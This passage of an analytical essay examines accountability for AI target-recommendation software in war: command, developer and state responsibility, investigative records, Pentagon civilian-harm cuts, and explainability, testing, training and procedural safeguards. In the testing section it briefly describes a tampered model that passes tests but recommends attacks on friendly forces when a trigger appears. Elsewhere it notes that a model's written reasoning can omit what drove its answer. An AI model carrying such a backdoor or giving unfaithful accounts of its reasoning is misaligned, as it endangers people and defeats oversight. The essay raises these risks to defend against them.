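In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, West (2024), a Canadian lawyer and former army officer, argues that fears that nobody will answer for such strikes are overblown. She covers both autonomous weapons and decision support for targeting. In her view, accountability does not depend on how much a human is involved in the decision, because commanders have the same responsibilities regardless.

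Commanders answer for their own orders. They also answer for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. West would ask whether the commander reasonably understood how the system works, authorised a lawful use that fitted the system's purpose, and responded properly if it malfunctioned or someone misused it. She thinks a commander who failed on any of these points would be liable for a resulting war crime.

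But the strike on the house may not be a war crime. Coco doubts that a commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes if the subordinates lacked the required intent, so the officer's honest mistake may protect her commander too. On the usual view, the software cannot be the guilty subordinate, because subordinates have to be people. Buchan and another lawyer, Nicholas Tsagourias, have suggested that "crime" could mean any prohibited act here, even if nobody had a guilty mind. Coco reports that neither courts nor states have adopted this reading.

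West is more convincing about what commanders must do than about whether courts could punish them. She says a commander who relies on a system that is worse than the available staff at telling civilians from combatants breaks the law, even if no civilian dies. That may be right, but the International Criminal Court would still need proof of intent and knowledge to convict.

Armies can act without that proof. West also describes a professional doctrine under which commanders are responsible for everything that affects their unit's performance, including its training and organisation. A superior could use it to remove a commander who gave his officers three minutes for each house, even if no one had committed a crime.

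Records would show what the commander could have known. If officers had already reported that the software had wrongly nominated two houses, he could not easily claim to be surprised by a third. An explanation of the fault would matter more for later strikes. Once engineers had told him that the software relied on old phone records, he could not keep using it in the same way and call the next mistake unforeseeable.

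### The company that made the software

If a programmer deliberately wrote unlawful targets into the software, their intent would be fairly clear. But most faults are accidental, and the developer is further from the deaths than the officer is. West says there are ways to hold manufacturers and programmers accountable if an investigation finds negligence, recklessness or intent, but she does not describe them.

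Lawsuits over such a strike may fail. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, victims' relatives sued the United States government and companies that helped build the ship's AEGIS system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because American law protects the government from such suits over combat activities in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the companies.

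An explanation may matter more for judging the developer than for judging anyone else, because the developer's responsibility depends on where the fault arose. The developer may have trained the model badly, the army may have given it old data, or army engineers may have lowered the threshold after delivery. After the Minab school strike, for example, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

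A log of the inputs, thresholds and model versions would settle part of such a dispute. But suppose the log shows that the model received correct data and still gave an ordinary house a score of 0.91. Investigators would then need engineers to find out why, and the company might be the only one with enough access to the model.

### The state

A state can be held responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the acts of a state's organs, including its armed forces, count as the state's own, even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A state that has broken the law of war must stop the unlawful conduct, offer appropriate guarantees that it will not happen again, and make full reparation.

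West argues that a state is still responsible when its autonomous weapon behaves unpredictably, because it accepted that risk when it deployed the weapon. The argument seems at least as strong for decision support, where one of the state's own officers also approved the attack.

Someone still has to show that the strike broke the law. Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible if its officers took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, and about what "feasible" means. According to West, when states negotiated the rule, some took "feasible" to mean whatever was practicable in the circumstances, including those relevant to military success. The official commentary suggests that this is too broad, because military success could then take priority over protecting civilians.

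On either reading, investigators would need to know whether a drone was available to observe the house and how long the strike could have waited. Good records would show both. The reason for the software's score would matter more later, when the state has to prevent a similar strike.

The surviving relatives would usually depend on another government to press their claim. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without accepting legal liability.

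### Blaming the person who approved

An autonomous weapon can attack a house that no person decided to attack, and the commander who launched it may truthfully say that he never considered that house. When a system only supports decisions, a named officer approves the strike, but if she sees only a score and has three minutes to decide, she may know little more about the house than the commander did.

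She may then take the blame for a failure that others caused. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person who approved the strike is easier to connect to the deaths than the people who bought the software, set its threshold and decided how many nominations each officer would handle. The Patriot tactical director was in a similar position when an Army board recommended reprimanding him after the F-18 shootdown.

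This worry remains even if, as Coco concludes, officers would often escape conviction, because the army can end an officer's career without a trial. Coco suggests that legislators consider punishing negligence, or even no longer requiring proof of a guilty state of mind, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. He hopes this would make operators more careful. Early studies found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their decisions, though he notes that researchers dispute this finding.

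A negligence offence could easily make the officer's position worse. If the army allows her three minutes for each house, threatening her with prison will not give her more time or a second source. The offence would be fairer if it also covered the people who set the time limit.

West's reliance on ordinary command responsibility has the advantage of directing attention to whoever trained the approving officer and organised her work. West insists that commanders should not rely on a system unless they are confident they can use it lawfully. But command responsibility protects the officer only if investigators look beyond her, and they may not if the commander runs the investigation.

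### Why investigators need records first

Commanders must investigate alleged violations by their subordinates, and West notes that failing to do so itself violates international law. A record of how the software was used may help such an investigation more than an explanation the officer could have read before the strike.

If the army saved the exact inputs, the threshold and the version of the model, engineers could rerun the software months later. They could remove the phone data and see whether the score fell, which might give them an explanation nobody had time to find during the operation. Without those inputs, they might be unable to reconstruct the output of even a program whose rules anyone can read, because its database may have changed since the strike.

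Investigators also need to know what the people did, including how long the officer looked at the house and whether anyone had warned her about it. An explanation of the model would not include these facts. The international lawyer Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, calls for tamper-resistant records of every input and decision. He also wants each stage of a system's life, from data collection to use, linked to identifiable people or teams. This could keep the officer from being blamed alone, because investigators could also find out who had set the threshold.

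Even a complete record of an opaque model may not show why it made an error. West, drawing on the legal scholar Peter Margulies, says that target nominations must be transparent and interpretable for a review after an operation to be meaningful. That is true if the aim is to repair the software. But even if nobody knows why the score was 0.91, the army could suspend the software, compensate the relatives and discipline anyone who skipped a required check.

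### Who is left to investigate?

An army also needs people who can notice when it has hit the wrong house and examine the records. In August 2022, the United States adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), found that the department had not fully met any of the objectives by then. The review did not examine AI targeting, but it is good evidence of how much capacity the department has to investigate any strike.

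By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of its eleven objectives and partly completed the rest. It had set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and the Army was building a database of standardised civilian harm reports. The database was due for first use that October. Then the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed cutting back or abolishing much of the programme.

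The defence secretary had still not announced a decision by April 2026. By then, the Army had stopped funding the database, the steering committee had stopped meeting and many of the staff had left. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the department "may not comply" with the civilian casualty policy that federal law requires it to have.

Some of the problems began before the cuts. Hiring had been slow, and the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. The Joint Staff disputed several findings, but the inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had offered no additional evidence. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told lawmakers the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that some of the disruption came from restructuring.

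Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relies on reporting by The Intercept, says that the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, and Central Command's own team from ten to one. Central Command went to war with Iran a few months later. The Intercept (2026) reports that the commander overseeing that war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped to corroborate such reports.

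The Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. If investigators used the assistant to assess a strike that software had recommended, they would have to check the assistant's conclusions too. The backlash over civilian deaths might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme, according to an August article by Rose and Allam (2026), *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

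## What should be required of decision-support systems?

Most proposals aim to keep anyone from acting on a wrong recommendation, because an investigation afterward comes too late for the family in the house. The proposals address different failures, and each has a drawback.

| Requirement | What an army would have to do | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Use models that people can follow, or give reasons with each nomination | Outputs that rest on bad reasons | Reading time, and possibly accuracy | Convincing reasons can make a wrong nomination more persuasive |
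| Testing | Measure errors in stated conditions and forbid use elsewhere | Software that fails in unfamiliar places | Test data, and new tests after updates | Good average results don't show whether this vehicle is a tank |
| Training | Have staff work with the particular system before a war | Misplaced trust | Staff time | What staff learn goes out of date when the software changes |
| Procedure | Give staff independent evidence, time and authority to refuse | Approval without judgement | Speed and people | Staff may just go through the motions |

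### Requiring explanations

A strict rule would stop an army from using any opaque model to nominate targets, which might force engineers to build a different model. A milder rule would allow opaque models if each nomination came with an explanation, such as a heatmap or a list of factors. Engineers could add these explanations to the existing model.

According to *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), explanations take up people's time and computing power, and requiring them may push developers towards simple rule-based models that predict less well. The paper still argues that explanations are often well worth providing when the stakes are high, and predicts that the loss of accuracy will shrink as methods improve.

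If Rudin is right, an army might lose little accuracy by using simple models for phone records. But the survey *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that complicated models can be more accurate when the pattern is complicated and the data is plentiful and varied. It adds that researchers need standard measures of explanation quality to study the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Armies have the same problem, because they can count wrong labels but have no agreed unit for explainability.

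In their 2021 article, Kwik and Van Engers left open how much accuracy an army may give up for transparency. In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), they propose that an army should put performance first once a system meets the legal minimums for both. They read the law of war as setting these minimums. According to the Asser Institute (2024), a Dutch centre for international law, they base this on principles such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians.

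The guideline is for AI in weapons, but an army could also apply it when choosing a tank classifier for a command post. Suppose the army accepts at most 80 wrong nominations in every 1,000, and wants people to be able to see which parts of a picture raised the score. It can choose from four programs, with invented figures:

| Program | What people can see | Wrong nominations per 1,000 | Share that officers catch | Wrong attacks |
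|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only a score | 30 | 10% | 27 |
| B | A heatmap | 50 | 30% | 35 |
| C | Each part it matched, next to a labelled example | 70 | 60% | 28 |
| D | Every hand-written rule | 120 | 60% | 48 |

Program A is the most accurate, but it falls below the minimum for explainability, and Program D falls below the minimum for performance. Of the other two, B is the better choice under the guideline because it makes fewer mistakes.

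That would be a sensible choice for a missile, which attacks without anyone reviewing its labels. With decision support, officers can catch some of the software's mistakes, and C's mistakes are easier to spot. For example, an officer might notice that the "gun barrel" C has matched is really the arm of a loader. With C, the army would make 28 wrong attacks instead of 35. The guideline can still work for decision support if the army measures how well the officers and the software perform together, which would lead it to choose C.

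The weakest assumption here is the share of mistakes that officers catch, because explanations often failed to help people in experiments. If officers caught only 30% of C's mistakes, there would be 49 wrong attacks, and B would be the better choice. An army would have to measure this share with its own staff before choosing a system.

Program A would lead to 27 wrong attacks, one fewer than C. An army that excludes A accepts an extra wrong attack in return for software that engineers can repair more easily. This could save lives if one repair prevents dozens of later mistakes, but that isn't guaranteed. The guideline is also qualitative, so the army has to set the minimums itself. If it set the explainability minimum low enough for A to pass, it would choose A under the same guideline.

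The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* would give explainability more weight, because whether an attack is lawful often depends on the explanation the attacker can offer. Reliabilists in medical ethics would give it less, because they hold that accuracy matters more (*The Allure of Simplicity*, 2023). Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective, and reliabilists would judge AI by the same standard. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen similarly argue that people can trust a model that is justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

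The comparison with drugs is weaker in war. Doctors can usually find out whether a patient recovered, while an army may never learn whether a building it destroyed contained weapons. The enemy also tries to make the software fail, for instance by disguising tanks as lorries.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, takes a position between these two, arguing that people need to be able to explain their *decisions* and can do so even with an opaque system if it has the right role. For example, an officer might look at a vehicle because the classifier flagged it, but approve the strike because drone footage shows a turret and a gun crew. She can then fully explain her decision even if nobody can explain the score, which she couldn't do if the score were her only reason. An army could therefore require officers to give a reason for each strike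 that would still hold without the software's recommendation. This would make officers look for evidence, though it would not help engineers repair the classifier.

### Requiring tests in stated conditions

A testing requirement would make an army find out where its software works and use it only there. The tank classifier might come with a statement that it flags 90% of tanks and 5% of tractors on summer farmland in daylight. Officers could not use it in snow until someone had tested it in those conditions.

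Engineers can also work with such a requirement more easily than with a general principle. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation to military lawyers, Kwik (2026) describes how hard it is to turn abstract legal norms into concrete specifications, particularly for developers without legal expertise. This can lead to poor investments and features that don't comply with the law. A developer can build to a specification like "no more than 5% of tractors flagged in snow," and a buyer can check it much more easily than "appropriately understandable."

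Testing takes more work than it may seem. As with missiles, testers would need about 300 trials without a mistake to be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. If they wanted that confidence for every combination of four seasons, three kinds of terrain, and day or night, they would need 24 sets of trials, or about 7,200 pictures. They could reuse the pictures after an update, but only if the developers hadn't trained the new version on them and the enemy hadn't changed its camouflage.

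In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo on Pentagon policy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for the United States to spend more on testing AI that contributes to decisions to use force. They propose realistic simulated "military ranges" that would test systems under time pressure and in crises that could escalate. Testers could also use such a range to measure how many of a system's mistakes the staff catch, which they can't do by testing the software alone.

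They also describe a fault that ordinary testing might never reveal. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but recommends attacks on friendly forces when a trigger appears. Research suggests that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including testers' deliberate attempts to provoke it. Running more tests won't help if none includes the trigger. Engineers therefore have a reason to study how a model works, even if officers never see the results.

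Tests of the software can also miss faults in the data it will later receive. A program could pass every test run on current records and still recommend a school as a target because a database lists it as a naval base.

### Training people with the system they will use

Wood would put most of the effort into the people who use AI systems. His "humans-as-handlers" approach is a programme for training soldiers and using these systems, based on his comparison of AI with combat dogs.

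Wood wants handlers involved from training onward. They would learn what data developers use, see what mistakes the system makes and how developers correct them, and try to trick or "break" it themselves. To trick the tank classifier, they might park tractors under camouflage nets, attach pipes to trailers and photograph tanks from unusual angles. A handler who has fooled the classifier with a pipe will probably check more carefully the next time it identifies a gun barrel.

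During operations, handlers would decide whether the system was safe to use in each situation, and would have to halt a strike if the danger to civilians was too great. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have some say in how to retrain the system, so they would know what had changed before they used it again.

Wood accepts that explanations can help a handler who already knows the system well. But he suggests that people might sometimes trust a system more if it gives no explanations, because it is then clear that they have to judge some things for themselves.

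Wood presents the approach as a sketch and acknowledges that AI differs from a dog, for example because one fault can spread to every platform on a network. Soldiers can also become too attached to their machines. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Attachment to a program on a screen seems less likely to get anyone killed in that way, but it could make an analyst slow to admit that the program has got worse.

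The approach would suit a small team with its own classifier better than a large targeting system, because thousands of people can't all help to train the same software. Armies also buy products that companies have already trained, and *Through a Glass, Darkly* lists off-the-shelf technology among the reasons commanders in Ukraine and Gaza find it hard to understand their systems. If an army adds a commercial language model to its targeting software, its staff can try to break the model, but they will have missed most of its training.

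Familiarity also depends on feedback, which targeting staff often lack. Without it, an analyst may become more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. Exercises with known answers would help, as would sending damage assessments to whoever reviewed the target nomination.

Wood also holds handlers responsible for what their systems do, so an army that adopts his approach should give handlers enough time to judge a system and the right to refuse to use it.

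### Changing the procedure

Procedural safeguards are useful even if the software remains opaque. One is to have officers judge the evidence before they see the software's advice. An officer could look at a picture, record what the vehicle seems to be, and only then see the software's label. If the label differed from the officer's judgment, a second officer would have to look at the picture.

This is harder with target nominations, because an officer who receives a picture already knows that the software has flagged it. The army could mix in unflagged pictures. If an officer saw 100 vehicles, knowing that only some had been flagged, she would have to look at each one properly. The extra pictures would also help find tanks that the software had missed. But if half the pictures were extras, she would have twice as many to check, and the software would save much less time.

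Another safeguard is to link each nomination to its source evidence and show the date of that evidence, which could have given staff a reason to check the school in Minab again. The army could also require a new picture if the last one was more than, say, 30 days old. Old evidence about a bunker may still be good because a bunker does not move, but a new picture could reveal that a family had started sheltering next to it.

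Links to evidence help only if officers have time to open them. Blanchard and Bruun identify speed as a risk in itself, because an army may carry out more attacks before it gets better information or discovers that civilians are present. A limit on pace would address this directly. If an army reviewed 1,000 nominations a day and required 20 minutes for each, the reviews would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If two people had to review each nomination separately, the army would need 84.

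Those numbers are small compared with the more than 2,000 people in the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, although reviewing is only part of a cell's work. An army could therefore use much of the software's speed and still review each target more carefully. The stronger military objection is that some decisions must be made quickly. A rocket launcher may fire and leave within 20 minutes, and a crew defending a ship against missiles has only seconds to respond. The rule would need exceptions for such cases, and commanders might use them too often. A record of each exception would at least show how often commanders used them.

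Officers also need real power to reject nominations. If they have to give reasons only when they reject one, approving is less work and refusing may be difficult. The army could require reasons for approvals as well, and make sure that a high rejection rate does not harm an officer's career. Requiring reasons for approvals fits well with Buijsman's idea, since the officer would have to write down why the evidence justified the strike.

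Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. Repeated review could catch changes that occur between a target's nomination and the strike. But several reviewers may each assume that another has checked the target, so the military would have to specify what each one must verify.

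Their memo also calls for logs and for readable written records of the AI's reasoning. Logs are safer because they record the system's inputs, its outputs and what people did. The memo recognises that the written reasoning has to be faithful, and suggests that the Pentagon make this a condition of purchase. That condition may be hard to meet at present, because a language model's written reasoning can leave out something that changed its answer.

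Commanders could turn some of these safeguards into orders through rules of engagement, which set out when and how troops may use force. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?*, a report on a workshop that explored this idea, concludes that armies also need thorough risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing training for operators. Unlike "Use appropriate judgement", an instruction such as "Do not attack a building if the newest picture of it is more than 30 days old" would be clear, and an investigator could easily check whether staff had obeyed it.

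Rosen and Anderson-Samways would put their safeguards into Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon could do this without waiting for other governments, but it could withdraw the safeguards just as easily.

### Where should states discuss these rules?

Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for international policy. They think the similarities and differences between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems could justify any of the three, and that the choice will depend on what governments and institutions are willing to take on. They do not say which governments prefer which option, but existing drafts and declarations give some indication.

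States could add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons, where diplomats have already built up expertise over more than a decade of work on human control and the risks to civilians. However, these diplomats mostly do not consider which technology a weapon uses, so they might neglect problems specific to AI, such as how armies collect data about the people their software assesses. They might also miss lessons from the regulation of AI in hospitals and policing.

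Scope would be another difficulty, because decision support includes tools for supply and forecasting as well as targeting. Delegates could consider only the systems closest to weapons and leave out most of the others, or consider everything and have little time for each. There is little sign of support for this option. The Geneva drafts leave out decision support, and the ICRC excludes it from its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

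A separate process would let states address these wider questions. It could be part of the General Assembly's work on military AI or the REAIM summits, or it could be a working group under the Geneva experts. Participants would first have to agree on its scope, which could take a long time, and they would need money and new research.

Two processes could also produce conflicting rules for the same machine. If one required explainability for autonomous weapons and the other required only training for decision support, a Patriot crew could change its legal duties by switching modes. To avoid this, Blanchard and Bruun suggest sharing expertise and progress between the two processes. Their first recommendation is that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, but they do not endorse creating one. The ICRC's separate recommendations on decision support would fit into such a process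 but do not depend on one.

The remaining option is to have no specific rules for decision-support systems and rely on general rules for military AI. This is the most flexible option, and states would not have to settle where decision support ends and autonomous weapons begin. It is also closest to what many governments have done so far, which is to endorse broad principles for all military AI. But such principles usually lack detailed measures, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target, to address particular risks.
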